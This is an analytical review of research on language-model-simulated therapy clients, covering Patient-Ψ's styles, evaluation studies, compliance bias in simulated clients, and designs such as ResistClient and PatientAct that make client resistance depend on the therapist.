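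In one case from Wang and colleagues' paper, a patient had not carried out her aunt's last request when the aunt died. The patient believes she is bad and worthless, and that her life has a purpose only if she meets other people's expectations. On her way to see a film, she gets a call from a friend who is upset about a breakup. She wants to see the film but feels guilty and ashamed, and gives it up. In a sample exchange, the trainee asks what was going through her mind when she answered the call. She says it's complicated, then adds, "I guess it's just my own problem. Things are wrong with me". She never says she is worthless, but the trainee could infer from this reply that she believes it.

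The psychologists next listed the styles that would be believable for each case. When a trainee chooses a style, the software picks at random from the cases that allow it. Some lists are long. *PatientPsi*, a documentation page for PatientHub, a later toolkit that includes Patient-Ψ, shows a sample profile for Alex, who is in recovery from substance abuse. He has ignored an invitation to his cousin's wedding because he expects his mother to be ashamed of him. His profile allows all six styles, three of them under the blunter names "hostile", "guarded" and "ingratiating", so it can produce six clients with the same history and beliefs.

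The plain style has no instruction. Each of the others lists three or four things the client "may" do. Pleasing clients may minimise their concerns to keep up a positive image, avoid expressing disagreement, and frequently seek approval. They may also agree readily with the therapist, "even if they may not fully understand or agree". That last clause makes the agreement superficial by requiring the model to keep the client's opinion separate from the client's words. The model seems unlikely to manage this for long, since the prompt has no place to record the private opinion as the session goes on. After ten agreeable replies, the model writes the next one from an original diagram that still contains the belief and a conversation that contains ten statements against it.

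Under the tangent instruction, the client may begin to answer a question but "quickly veer off into unrelated topics". The client may also tell irrelevant anecdotes, find it difficult to stay focused, and "require redirection" to return to the point. The partial answer is useful because it gives the therapist something to come back to. However, the instruction does not distinguish between a therapist who picks up the client's own thread and one who cuts the client off.

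GPT-4 receives all this as a single prompt. The prompt first casts the model as a patient who has been in therapy for several weeks. It then gives the history and the diagram, which the model must not refer to the diagram directly, since a real patient wouldn't think in those terms. Next, it describes the situation and the client's thoughts, emotions and behaviour in it, and then lists five guidelines. The first is the style instruction. The other four require natural speech with hesitations and pauses, gradual disclosure of deeper concerns, consistency with the profile, and a flowing conversation that responds to the therapist's questions.

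Some of these guidelines conflict with the styles. The fifth rules out "abrupt or disconnected responses", but a reserved client should be rather abrupt, and a tangential client should seem disconnected. The guideline on gradual disclosure applies to every style, so even the plain client holds something back at first. These conflicts leave the strength of each style unclear, so GPT-4 may express a style more strongly in some sessions than in others.

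In the training exercise, the trainee reads the client's history and talks to the client, fills in a blank copy of the diagram, and then compares it with the diagram used to simulate the client. The styles make it harder to find out what the client thinks. The trainee doesn't have to change the client's beliefs or repair the relationship, and the feedback covers the completed diagram but not how the trainee dealt with resistance.

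### The study of 20 experts and 13 trainees

Wang and colleagues tested Patient-Ψ with 20 mental health practitioners and 13 social work students. Each participant had two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with plain GPT-4, in random order. Each session took about ten minutes, including filling in the diagram. The practitioners then compared the two systems on a scale from -2 to 2, where 2 meant Patient-Ψ was much better and 0 meant the two were about the same.

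Experts rated Patient-Ψ's conversational style as closer to that of real patients than plain GPT-4's, by an average of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.6). The advantage was 1.1 points for emotional states and 0.6 for distorted thinking. Overall, they rated Patient-Ψ 1.3 points above both GPT-4 and traditional methods such as peer role play and textbook examples. They found GPT-4 too forthcoming, and one said that talking to it was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

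The comparison somewhat favored Patient-Ψ. The prompt for plain GPT-4 was two sentences long and described a patient with problems such as depression and anxiety. It had no cognitive model, style, or guideline about hesitation or gradual disclosure. The result shows that a detailed prompt is better than a very short one, but not how much the styles contributed. The team could have measured this by giving GPT-4 the same cases with and without the style instructions. Participants could also tell the systems apart, since only Patient-Ψ came with a choice of styles and a reference diagram.

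Patient-Ψ's smallest advantage over plain GPT-4 was for distorted thinking, even though that is what the cognitive model supplies. Plain GPT-4 can probably invent plausible depressive thoughts without help, but it states them too clearly. Instructions about how the client talks address this more directly than a better description of the client's beliefs.

Experts also rated how accurately each simulated client reflected its cognitive model, which gave 40 ratings. The average was 4.0 out of 5 overall and between 4.1 and 4.3 for the separate components, but the experts had to see the right answer to give these ratings. The diagrams they filled in are a harder test. Wang and colleagues scored these with F1, a measure that equals 1 when someone chooses all the right categories and no wrong ones. The experts scored 0.77 for the three broad groups of core belief, but only 0.44 for the 19 specific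 beliefs. For example, they could usually tell that a client felt helpless, but often not whether the client felt trapped, incompetent or out of control. Ten minutes may be too short to tell, though seeing the answer can also make a client seem more accurate.

Accuracy and realism sometimes conflicted. One expert wanted the clients to use more emotion words, since a text conversation can't show facial expressions. Another thought emotion words made the clients less realistic, because the people this expert worked with in prison hardly used any. The second expert is probably right about guarded clients, even if trainees then fill in the emotion box less accurately.

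All 20 experts preferred having a choice of conversational styles, and one said that the styles "are more reflective of actual patients". Of the experts, 95% thought that the choice would help trainees work with varied patients and feel more confident. Seven of the 13 trainees started with the plain style, and five of those seven then moved to a harder one. Across their 26 sessions, trainees chose plain 11 times, reserved six times, upset four times, and pleasing and tangent twice each. These numbers suggest that offering a choice may not be enough. An instructor who thinks trainees need to practise with clients who agree insincerely would probably have to assign the pleasing style.

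Both groups expected practice with Patient-Ψ to improve trainees' skills more than practice with plain GPT-4, by 1.4 points according to the experts and 1.1 according to the trainees. These are opinions after two short sessions. The study did not measure skill, and Wang and colleagues call for randomised trials with objective measures. The team also did not report results for each style, and each came up in only six to eight of the experts' 40 sessions, too few for a reliable comparison. The 1.3 average could therefore include a style that didn't work at all. The study doesn't show, for instance, whether experts found the pleasing client as convincing as the upset one, or whether they would have recognised either style without being told.

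### Why did language models disagree with the experts?

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues tried to replace them with LLM judges, language models that score a conversation. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B read the same conversations as the experts and answered the same questions about realism. The experts had given Patient-Ψ an average of 4.10 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06. Both models also reversed the experts' ranking by rating plain GPT-4 as the more realistic patient. They did the same for emotional states, conversational style and distorted thinking.

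GPT-4 did well on other questions about the conversations. From five options, it correctly identified the client's situation 97% of the time and the client's behaviour 84% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its F1 scores for core beliefs were also close to those of the experts.

Wang and colleagues think GPT-4 and experienced clinicians judge simulated patients differently because GPT-4 learned CBT theory well in training. When it plays a patient without much guidance, it describes the patient's problems explicitly, as a therapist would. The same training leads it to rate explicit descriptions as good portrayals when it acts as a judge. Clinicians rate them lower because real patients seldom explain themselves so well.

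Models' preference for their own writing can't be the main reason for the gap, because Patient-Ψ also ran on GPT-4, and Llama 3 made the same mistake about text it hadn't written. Part of the gap may exist because the judges worked from transcripts, whereas the experts had been in the conversations and had felt how hard it was to get anything out of the client. Wang and colleagues did not test this by giving the transcripts to other experts.

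The reversal matters especially for resistance. If a judge rewards clients for being clear about their problems, a developer who relies on its scores will gradually remove the vagueness, evasion and insincere agreement that the styles were meant to supply. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) cites the reversal as a reason to distrust judges with generic prompts. It still uses a language model, but for narrower tasks, such as labelling each client message as positive, negative or neutral. It then compares the pattern across a conversation with human conversations, most of which involved crowd workers or actors. The resulting rankings agreed well with the preferences of 20 mental health professionals (kappa = 0.82), although the professionals only compared simulators at least four ranks apart. So a language model can help assess simulated clients if it is given narrow tasks rather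 than a general question about realism.

### A style that doesn't change

The main limit of Patient-Ψ's design is that the client's style stays fixed for the session, because the software inserts the style instruction once, before the first message, and never revises it. In their account of PatientAct, Sabour and colleagues object to static styles because a client with a fixed resistant style resists empathic and dismissive therapists alike.

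Suppose Ruth, the client who fears losing her job, has the reserved style. One therapist notices that she is uneasy, says there's no hurry, and asks what it was like to see the manager's comments. Another tells her she is being irrational and repeats the question about evidence. A real Ruth would probably open up a little to the first therapist and shut down with the second. The simulated Ruth is instructed in both sessions to be brief, vague and distrustful, and to need more prompting before she opens up. If anything, the second therapist meets that condition better, because repeating a question is prompting. Gradual disclosure has a similar problem, since the guideline links it to extensive dialogue and not to anything the therapist does well.

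The two conversations would not be identical, because GPT-4's replies depend on what the therapist says and may soften when the therapist is kind. But the prompt doesn't specify when the client should soften or by how much, so the change depends on the model's general tendencies. Language models tend to become agreeable whoever they are talking to, and later measurements showed that Patient-Ψ clients become cheerful much faster than people do. If a client relaxes after several turns, a trainee therefore can't tell whether technique or the model's tendency was responsible.

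A fixed style is reasonable for the exercise that Wang and colleagues designed, in which trainees only have to work out what a client believes. The trainees need an obstacle, and a stable one makes their results easier to compare, as it does with a standardised patient. A fixed style is a serious fault when someone uses the same client to teach trainees how to respond to resistance, or to test whether a therapist chatbot can reduce it.

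### Reuse in PatientHub

Other researchers can now use the six styles without rebuilding Patient-Ψ. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) collects 16 patient simulators in one software framework, so researchers can run them against the same therapist and score them the same way. In the framework's version of Patient-Ψ, the style is a single setting. According to the paper, the default style is "upset", so researchers who don't change it will test every therapist on an angry client.

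The framework also tests whether clients react to the therapist. Sabour and colleagues wrote one therapist who follows CBT and another who is cold, dismissive and sometimes sarcastic. An LLM judge scored how appropriate each client's resistance was from 1 to 5, where 3 meant adequate. Patient-Ψ scored 2.44 with the CBT therapist and 2.88 with the cold one. A client who resisted both equally would produce this pattern, since resistance is more appropriate when the therapist is unpleasant. But a client who was too compliant with both could also score low, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Sabour and colleagues treat such ratings as illustrative only, partly because of the reversal that Wang and colleagues found.

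Sabour and colleagues also built a variant called Ψ-Doh, which took only 72 additional lines of code. Before each reply, it estimates how much the client trusts the therapist and adjusts how much the client cooperates and discloses. It then checks its draft reply and rewrites it if necessary. Ψ-Doh scored higher than Patient-Ψ on appropriate resistance with both therapists. They don't call this an improvement, because Ψ-Doh checks its replies against criteria that overlap with the judge's.

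## Do simulated clients resist as real clients do?

Simulated clients usually disclose, agree and improve sooner than real clients do, a tendency researchers call compliance bias. Developers who try to correct this sometimes produce a client that rejects everything the therapist offers. Most studies compare simulated clients with each other or with people who are acting, so it is hard to say how much resistance a realistic client should show.

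### Counting cooperative replies

In 2026 Liu and colleagues compared their simulator, ResistClient, with Patient-Ψ, AnnaAgent and a motivational interviewing simulator by Yang and colleagues. AnnaAgent attaches a randomly chosen emotional state to each of the client's turns, and the client profiles in Yang's simulator include a receptivity score from 1 to 5. All four ran on the same underlying model and used the same 50 client profiles. The therapist was always SoulChat2.0, a language model trained for counselling. A separate model ended each session once the client had accepted a suggestion, seemed relieved or wanted to stop, or after 50 turns.

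| Simulator | What made the client difficult | Cooperative replies | Average turns | Realism (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | No style named | 87.94% | 11.24 | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent | Instruction to resist, plus random emotions | 78.62% | 12.65 | 1.95 |
| Yang and colleagues | Receptivity held between 1 and 3 | 62.33% | 16.67 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | Training on resistant replies, plus definitions of resistance | 60.84% | 17.88 | 2.39 |

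Patient-Ψ cooperated in 88% of its replies, but this is weaker evidence of compliance bias than it looks, because Liu and colleagues probably ran it with the plain conversational style or with none. The prompt in the appendix has only a placeholder for the client's style, and the main text describes Patient-Ψ as a simulator that doesn't explicitly model challenging behaviour. Cooperating that often isn't obviously a fault in a client that nobody has asked to resist. The upset or reserved style might have lowered the rate considerably.

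AnnaAgent provides better evidence, because its simulated client cooperated in nearly four out of five replies even though the prompt describes the client as resistant to the counsellor and reluctant to accept help.

Language models can evidently resist often enough, though, when the prompt describes how. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 existing conversations, kept the counsellor's lines fixed, and had various language models write the client's replies. The prompt described five kinds of resistance and two kinds of cooperation, and the models had to reason about which one fitted before replying. Six models with no special training resisted in 36% to 45% of turns.

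Their timing was poor, though. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, resisted in 45% of turns, but only 37% of those replies were appropriate, and it missed about half of the places where resistance was due. ResistClient, the same model after further training, resisted less often (38% of turns), but 70% of its resistant replies were appropriate, and it resisted in 79% of the places where resistance was due. A cooperation rate doesn't capture this difference, since a client who resists at random can have the same rate as one who resists when the therapist pushes too hard.

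### What rate would be realistic?

Liu and colleagues reasonably treat a lower cooperation rate as a sign of a more challenging client, but a more challenging client isn't necessarily more realistic. For example, a client who insulted the therapist in every reply would have a cooperation rate of zero but wouldn't be realistic. To conclude that a rate of 61% is more realistic than 88%, one would need to know how often real clients cooperate in similar sessions.

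The observational studies that Shekarak Ghashghaei cites put resistance at 12% to 20% of a CBT session. Patient-Ψ failed to cooperate in 12% of its replies, which is at the bottom of that range, and ResistClient did so in 39%, about twice the top. The comparison is rough because the studies measured a share of a spoken session, not of replies, and ResistClient is supposed to represent difficult clients, not average ones. Still, the simulators' ranking could reverse if the aim were to simulate a typical client.

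ResistClient's rate of resistance probably reflects its training data. In the fixed conversations, ResistClient resisted in 38.0% of turns, and 70.4% of those replies were appropriate, so appropriate resistance made up 26.8% of all turns. That was 79.0% of the resistance that was due, so resistance was due in about 34% of turns. The scores of the other seven models in the experiment give the same figure. A language model had written this resistance into the conversations, so ResistClient may have learned to resist about as often as that model included it.

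The realism scores also suggest that how often a client resists is not the main factor in realism. Counsellors gave these scores after talking to each simulated client themselves. The simulator by Yang and colleagues was 26 percentage points less cooperative than Patient-Ψ, but scored only 0.14 higher on realism. ResistClient scored a further 0.38 higher, with almost the same level of cooperation as Yang and colleagues' simulator. Liu and colleagues explain that the low-receptivity client kept repeating the same few patterns, whereas ResistClient varied its resistance and fitted it to the situation.

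That explanation is plausible, but ResistClient had two advantages. The test profiles came from the dataset used to train it. The four counsellors who rated the finished simulators had also scored the replies that ResistClient learned from, so it had in effect trained on its judges' preferences. Counsellors who hadn't helped build it might have preferred it by a smaller margin.

Liu and colleagues' automatic measure of coherence averages how similar in meaning each of the client's replies is to the one before. ResistClient scored highest, at 0.73, against 0.51 for Patient-Ψ, but a client who kept repeating the same objection would also score very high.

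### Simulated clients compared with people

Hoang and colleagues built their benchmark, PSI-Bench, from 1,398 human conversations related to depression. Of these, 923 are chats between crowdworkers, one seeking support and the other giving it, and the rest are transcripts of counselling and motivational interviewing. The team derived a client profile from each conversation, gave the profile to a simulator, and had the simulated client talk to a language-model therapist for up to 16 turns. They tested two frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, the second of which turns experts' feedback into written principles for the client's behaviour. They ran each framework on seven language models, for a total of 14 simulators.

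PSI-Bench compares the simulated and human conversations on five measures:

- **Stage of change:** whether each message shows a client who is stuck in a problem, beginning to reflect, or changing, or is merely filler.
- **Tone:** whether the message is positive, negative or neutral.
- **Vocabulary:** how varied the client's words are over the conversation.
- **Length:** words per message and per sentence.
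- **Markers of depression:** how often the client uses absolute words such as "always" and "never", words for low mood, and hesitations.

Each measure gives a score for similarity to the human conversations, and the overall score, out of 100, is their average.

The stages of change show compliance bias most clearly. Most clients, human and simulated, began stuck in a problem. Most simulated clients had left that stage by about the third turn, while more than 40% of the human clients were still in it throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated clients' tone also changed quickly from negative to positive, with a marked shift by the fourth turn. The human clients' tone varied more from person to person, and 30% to 50% of them were neutral at any given turn.

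PSI-Bench doesn't score resistance itself, but these results bear on it. A client who has reached a new understanding and started making plans by the fourth message has little left to resist. Much resistance consists of neutral messages, such as a guarded client's "fine" or "I suppose so", which show no clear emotion and say nothing about change. The simulators produced hardly any of these after the first turn. Their messages were also far too long, averaging between 64 and 319 words, compared with 18 for the human clients.

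Simulated clients were also too similar to each other. The standard deviation of vocabulary variety was 23.8 among the human clients but between about 7 and 10 for each simulator, even though every client had a different profile. A trainee who practises on many simulated clients may get less variety than the profiles suggest.

Patient-Ψ took the top three places and scored higher than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven language models. With the seventh, Llama 3.3 70B, the two were practically tied. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework can matter more than the model. The highest score, 61.8, came from Patient-Ψ on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the test. Even with this combination, messages averaged 142 words, nearly eight times the human average.

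Neither larger nor smaller models were consistently better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored above the much larger gpt-oss-120b in both frameworks, while among the Llama models, the smaller one did better in Patient-Ψ and the larger one in Roleplay-doh. Only one of the seven models, GPT-4.1 mini, was proprietary, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

The 20 mental health professionals voted in groups of five, and their majority preferences largely matched the ranking. They saw only the first three messages from each simulated client, so their choices are weak evidence of whether clients improve too quickly later on. They agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.43). Their labels for single messages better support the findings on pace, because these matched the benchmark's labels 80% of the time for stage of change and 85% for tone.

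Another difficulty is that the simulated clients were talking to a language model, while the human clients were talking to a person. If the model therapist hurried towards solutions, it may have led the client to do the same. Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern with a second therapist, but that was also a language model.

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) covers 138 German text chats in which students acted as counsellors. Another student played the client in 64 chats, and a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, simulated the client in the other 74. Both kinds of client used the same case studies. A trained classifier then sorted every sentence by its function.

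Human role-players devoted 59% of their sentences to exploring and clarifying the problem, compared with 45% for simulated clients. Simulated clients devoted more to help and problem-solving (18% against 11%) and twice as much to closing formalities. They therefore hurry towards solutions with human counsellors too, so the therapist model alone probably did not cause the pattern in PSI-Bench.

The students also behaved differently with simulated clients. They used 12% of their sentences to steer or structure the conversation, compared with 23% with human clients, and used a larger share to reflect facts back. They asked human clients more detailed questions about what the clients had already tried. Some of the steering was practical, such as explaining how long the chat would last, so the difference partly reflects the setting. But students who practise on clients that volunteer their problems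 and then move on to solutions presumably get less experience of leading a conversation that has stalled.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the human clients were students acting a part. Classmates tend to be lenient in role play, so the gap between simulated and real clients could be larger than the one the study measured. Mixtral 8x7B was also an old model when the study appeared, and Rudolph and colleagues ran it in a compressed form. A current model might do better, or worse if Hoang and colleagues are right about capable models.

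### Why are simulated clients so compliant?

The usual explanation for why simulated clients resist too little is how developers train language models. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further using people's ratings of its replies, which tends to make it agreeable and ready to do what the user asks. In a therapy simulation the user is the therapist, so the model tends to go along with the therapist even when it is playing a client who should resist.

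Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) say in *Scaffolding Empathy* that this agreeableness makes it hard to simulate resistant or deceptive clients. They developed SimPatient, which lets counsellors practise motivational interviewing with a simulated client who misuses alcohol. SimPatient tracks the client's sense of control, confidence, self-awareness and response to alcohol's rewards, and shows the counsellor how each has changed. The students and professionals who tried it were very satisfied, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether the simulated client resists as a real one would.

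Agreeableness explains the results for AnnaAgent well, since its client mostly cooperated despite instructions to resist. But six models not trained for the task resisted in 36% to 45% of turns when the prompt gave them definitions, which suggests that general training hasn't made models incapable of opposing the user. Agreeableness seems to be a default that models return to when their instructions are vague.

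A shortage of examples may also contribute. Liu and colleagues point out that public counselling datasets contain little client resistance, because ethical rules and privacy edits tend to remove it. A model trained on few examples of resistance has little basis for reproducing it, whatever its later training rewards.

Another proposed cause is that the prompt usually gives the model the client's whole profile at the start. Real clients have to find words for their problems, and may not know what the problem is, while the simulated client only needs to paraphrase a tidy summary. Rudolph and colleagues attribute their results to this, saying that their simulated clients readily disclosed the problems in the prompt, which left more of the session for solutions. They didn't test the explanation, but a fairly easy test would be to give one simulated client the full profile and another the same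 facts a few at a time, and see whether the second spends longer on the problem.

In PSI-Bench, some simulators produced markers of depression in more than 90% of their messages, compared with 34% for people. These simulators seem to work through their profiles in every reply. However, message length could explain much of the difference, because a 142-word message is much more likely than an 18-word one to contain a marker such as "always" or "never".

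The remaining explanation is that the simulated clients sound like therapists. Hoang and colleagues suggest that larger models produce clients who are too coherent and self-aware, and who seem to be giving therapeutic guidance. The professionals in their study described the less convincing clients as polished, excessively self-reflective and too quick to propose coping strategies, and thought real clients would struggle to express themselves so early on. The clinicians who tested plain GPT-4 for the Patient-Ψ study had the same impression. But the ranking only partly supports the hypothesis about larger models, because the larger Llama model was more lifelike with Roleplay-doh.

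These causes can coexist, and they probably produce different parts of the bias. Agreeableness would make a client accept suggestions, a complete profile in the prompt would make it disclose too much, and talking like a therapist would make it show insight it shouldn't have yet. If so, fixing one fault may leave the others in place. For example, a client could refuse every suggestion and still explain, in well-organised paragraphs, that it refuses because it fears failure.

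### The client who refuses everything

A strong enough instruction can overcome a simulated client's agreeableness, but it can also make the client resist mechanically, as the repetitive low-receptivity client did in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, provides another example and also shows what counselors may learn from such clients.

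The trial recruited 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain. All had studied or were studying a relevant subject and had less than a year's counselling experience. In one 75-minute session, each participant chatted with three simulated clients: a man lonely over the holidays (ten minutes), a veteran trying to see his children again (twenty minutes), and a young adult with low self-esteem (ten minutes). During the middle chat, half the participants could get feedback from a language model on each reply, including suggestions for a better one. The other half practised without help. Classifiers trained on experts' annotations then measured how participants' replies had changed between the first chat and the last.

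The simulated clients ran on GPT-4o and used the Roleplay-doh method. Experienced counsellors had supplied principles for them to follow, such as doubting any encouragement, not being too aware of their own problems and being reluctant to open up. Participants consistently noticed that the clients resisted advice. Some valued this as preparation for real work, while others found it discouraging, and one called the client very cold.

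One participant with experience of substance-use work described the client as "in a loop" of politely refusing every suggestion. The participant thought most real people would instead lie after the third or fourth suggestion, calling it a really good idea and promising to try it just to make the counsellor stop. This is only one person's opinion, but a cooperation rate would not show why they found the client unrealistic. It kept refusing and never switched to superficial agreement, which is a different kind of resistance.

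Most participants were less critical, and at least 88 of the 94 rated each client as authentic, with averages above 6 out of 7. These ratings are weak evidence of realism because novices have met few real clients to compare with these simulated ones. In PSI-Bench, which compared simulated clients with human conversations, Roleplay-doh clients mostly scored below Patient-Ψ clients. However, the trial with novices used a different model and only the clients that other counsellors had rated most highly.

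The effects on skill were mixed. The share of replies that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among participants who practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who received it. That rise could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups was large and statistically clear (d = 0.72 standard deviations). Participants who received feedback also used more good reflections (up 3.7 points) and questions (up 6.6 points). These gains are less certain because the p-values were 0.034 and 0.018 and the study had 21 planned comparisons.

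Inappropriate suggestions fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 5.9 points without feedback and 5.5 with it. Louie and colleagues think the simulated clients caused both this drop and the loss of empathy. In their account, the clients pushed back against suggestions, so participants made fewer bad ones. But the clients reacted the same way to empathic and unempathic replies, so participants who had no other feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathic.

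The trial can't fully separate the effect of practice from differences between the clients, because everyone met the three clients in the same order and the last was less forthcoming about emotions than the first. Participants may have shown less empathy because she gave them less to respond to, and something about her may also explain why they gave bad advice less often. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, because both groups met her and participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. No group trained without simulated clients, so the trial shows the value of adding feedback to this practice, not the value of the practice itself. Louie and colleagues didn't test whether the skills lasted or carried over to real clients.

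Participants who practised alone also became more confident in their exploration skills, such as listening and reflecting feelings, while their empathy fell. After the last chat, 48% of them mentioned their suggestions when asked what they had done well, compared with 14% of those who had feedback. Some reworded the same solution to try to persuade the client. They apparently did not learn from the client's resistance that persuasion was the problem, perhaps because the client would have refused a better approach too.

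### Language, culture and text

Simulated clients have been compared with people in only a few settings. They turned to solutions too early in both Hoang and colleagues' English conversations and Rudolph and colleagues' German ones, despite different models and measures, so this part of compliance bias is probably not limited to one language. It is less clear how well the measurements of resistance apply in other countries. The profiles in Liu and colleagues' comparison came from Chinese counselling conversations, and the counsellors who rated the clients' realism work in China. They might accept a deferential client as realistic when a counsellor elsewhere would find the client oddly polite, or reject a blunt client when that counsellor often sees similar ones.

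Text chat removes some signs of resistance and changes others. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, the simulated clients answered almost instantly, and 45% of participants felt rushed in the first chat, though fewer did later. One participant asked a question that the client had already answered, and blamed the pace. A real client who doesn't want to answer may take several minutes to type "not really", and the delay can be a sign of reluctance to the counsellor. When a simulated client replies at once, its speed contradicts the reluctance it is supposed to show.

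People also send several messages in a row, or add an afterthought before the counsellor replies. Hoang and colleagues had to merge such messages to compare people with simulators that take strict turns. If a client disclosed something and then quickly sent "anyway it doesn't matter", perhaps to take the disclosure back, the second message would look like the end of the first once merged.

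## How can resistance be made to respond to the therapist?

The clients in the trial by Louie and colleagues reacted the same way to empathic and unempathic replies, so they taught trainees little about technique. To teach more, a simulator has to make the client's next reply depend on what the therapist has just done. Three designs from 2026 try to do this. PatientAct tracks how much the client trusts the therapist, and ODRA tracks resistance directly as a number. ResistClient works out the client's motives afresh before each reply, without keeping a number.

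Earlier simulators adjusted the client with a single control, such as openness, emotional state in AnnaAgent, or the receptivity score in Yang and colleagues' *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025). In that last simulator, clients with higher receptivity scores give more information about themselves, and deny, downplay and blame less. Sabour and colleagues object that a single control affects every topic equally, whereas a real client may talk freely about poor sleep while avoiding childhood memories.

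### PatientAct: trust unlocks memories

PatientAct starts from a fuller client profile than Patient-Ψ does. Besides the client's beliefs and automatic thoughts, the profile includes what made the client vulnerable, what triggered the current episode, what keeps it going and what stops it getting worse. It also describes what the client wants from the therapist and what they expect instead. In one sample profile, the client wants the therapist to take her pain seriously but expects the therapist to find her dramatic, so she discloses a little at a time and watches for signs of misunderstanding.

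The model that writes the client's replies always receives the parts of this profile that a client would readily show, such as the current problem and usual ways of coping. GPT-5.4 turns the rest into separate memory items and labels each with the minimum trust at which the client will share it, the topics that bring it up, and whether approaching it too early makes the client uncomfortable.

The client's trust runs on a seven-level scale from 1.0 (active refusal) to 4.0 (full openness). Sabour and colleagues took the levels from a study of 212 real counselling sessions by Srivastava and colleagues. Every session starts at 2.5, where the client takes part willingly but discloses only superficial things. The client reveals physical symptoms at low levels of trust, automatic thoughts at about 3.0, and the most painful memories only at 4.0.

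Suppose Ruth, the client who fears losing her job, remembers a teacher reading her worst essay aloud to the class, and this memory has a threshold of 4.0. Early in the session, the therapist asks whether she ever felt like this at school. PatientAct would handle the question roughly as follows:

1. The software compares the question with the topics attached to each memory. The memory of the teacher is relevant, but Ruth's trust is only 2.5, so it stays locked. Because it carries the discomfort label, the software notes that the therapist is close to a sensitive subject.
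2. A language model chooses Ruth's emotional reaction from a list of seven, including understood, challenged, scared and misunderstood, and rates its intensity. Here it might choose scared, at moderate intensity.
3. The model chooses one of eight behaviours, such as recounting events, exploring emotions or resisting. A question close to locked material makes resistance likely.
4. Since Ruth is resisting, the model picks one of seven forms of resistance to suit her coping habits and her reaction. If she tends to avoid things, she will probably say very little.
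5. The software attaches these choices to the therapist's message, and the model writes Ruth's reply: "Not really. School was fine."
6. The model judges how the exchange affected Ruth's trust, and the new level applies from the next turn.

At step 5, the model has been told how Ruth feels and how she should behave, but not about the memory of the teacher. Withholding the memory is a stronger safeguard than Patient-Ψ's guideline to disclose gradually, because the model can't reveal a memory it hasn't received, although it can still invent one.

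Trust rises or falls by 0.25 for a slight change and 0.5 for a significant one. By default it stays the same, even after an ordinary empathic reflection or a sensible follow-up question. It rises when the therapist respects the client's wish to change the subject, names something accurate that the client hasn't said, or tolerates a silence. It falls when the therapist pushes for disclosure, misses the client's resistance, sounds scripted, or tries a technique the client hasn't invited. With trust at 2.5, Ruth would need three significant gains or six slight ones before she could mention the teacher. A very good therapist might achieve this in 15 turns, the session length Sabour and colleagues used for testing, but it would rarely happen by accident.

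The client's attachment style, their habitual way of relating to people they depend on, also affects these changes. Anxious clients lose trust quickly if they sense rejection, avoidant clients gain it slowly, and disorganised clients may lose it even after a good exchange.

These rules suit some therapies better than others. Sabour and colleagues designed the profile to work with any kind of therapy, but a CBT therapist could lose Ruth's trust by asking her to examine a thought before she has invited it, which is standard practice in CBT. The therapist also can't influence some of the client's resistance, because the instructions make the client pull back after two or more productive turns in a row. Real clients may well do this, but a trainee who sees Ruth withdraw could wrongly conclude that the latest reply was clumsy.

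### How convincing are PatientAct's clients?

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with Patient-Ψ, AnnaAgent and the simulator by Yang and colleagues, which they call ConsistentMI. With an expert's help, they wrote 40 situations, half involving depression and half anxiety. All four simulators ran on GPT-4o and talked to the same therapist model. Ten people with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced them. Three of them rated each conversation. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 conversations. The team also tested three versions of PatientAct that each lacked one part.

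The table gives the human rating first and the judge's rating second.

| Simulator | Pace of disclosure | Quality of resistance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| Patient-Ψ | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct, every memory unlocked | 3.22 / 4.33 | 2.88 / 2.95 | 3.32 / 3.67 |
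| PatientAct, whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 / 4.38 | 2.78 / 2.67 | 3.27 / 3.73 |
| PatientAct, no reaction or behaviour steps | 3.75 / 4.75 | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

People rated PatientAct highest on these three qualities and on the other two, coherence and emotional authenticity. Its lead over the next-best system was largest for resistance. In one situation, the client was an older woman who had trouble at work and with her partner. PatientAct's version of her twice asked to leave a painful subject alone, and by the tenth turn she was asking the therapist to help her understand why she kept second-guessing things. Patient-Ψ's version had explained her fear of upsetting her partner by the fourth turn and was proposing solutions by the seventh.

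PatientAct seems to owe most of its advantage to keeping memories from the model until the client is ready to share them. Sabour and colleagues tested ablations, versions of PatientAct with one part missing. When they put its whole profile in the prompt, people rated it 0.15 to 0.30 points below Patient-Ψ on all five qualities, even though it still had the richer profile and still chose a reaction and a behaviour before each reply. The differences are small, but they fit Rudolph and colleagues' explanation for early disclosure. They are also evidence against Sabour and colleagues' own conclusion that a good profile improves realism more than dynamic mechanisms do on their own, which they based partly on Patient-Ψ coming second on most qualities with a static profile.

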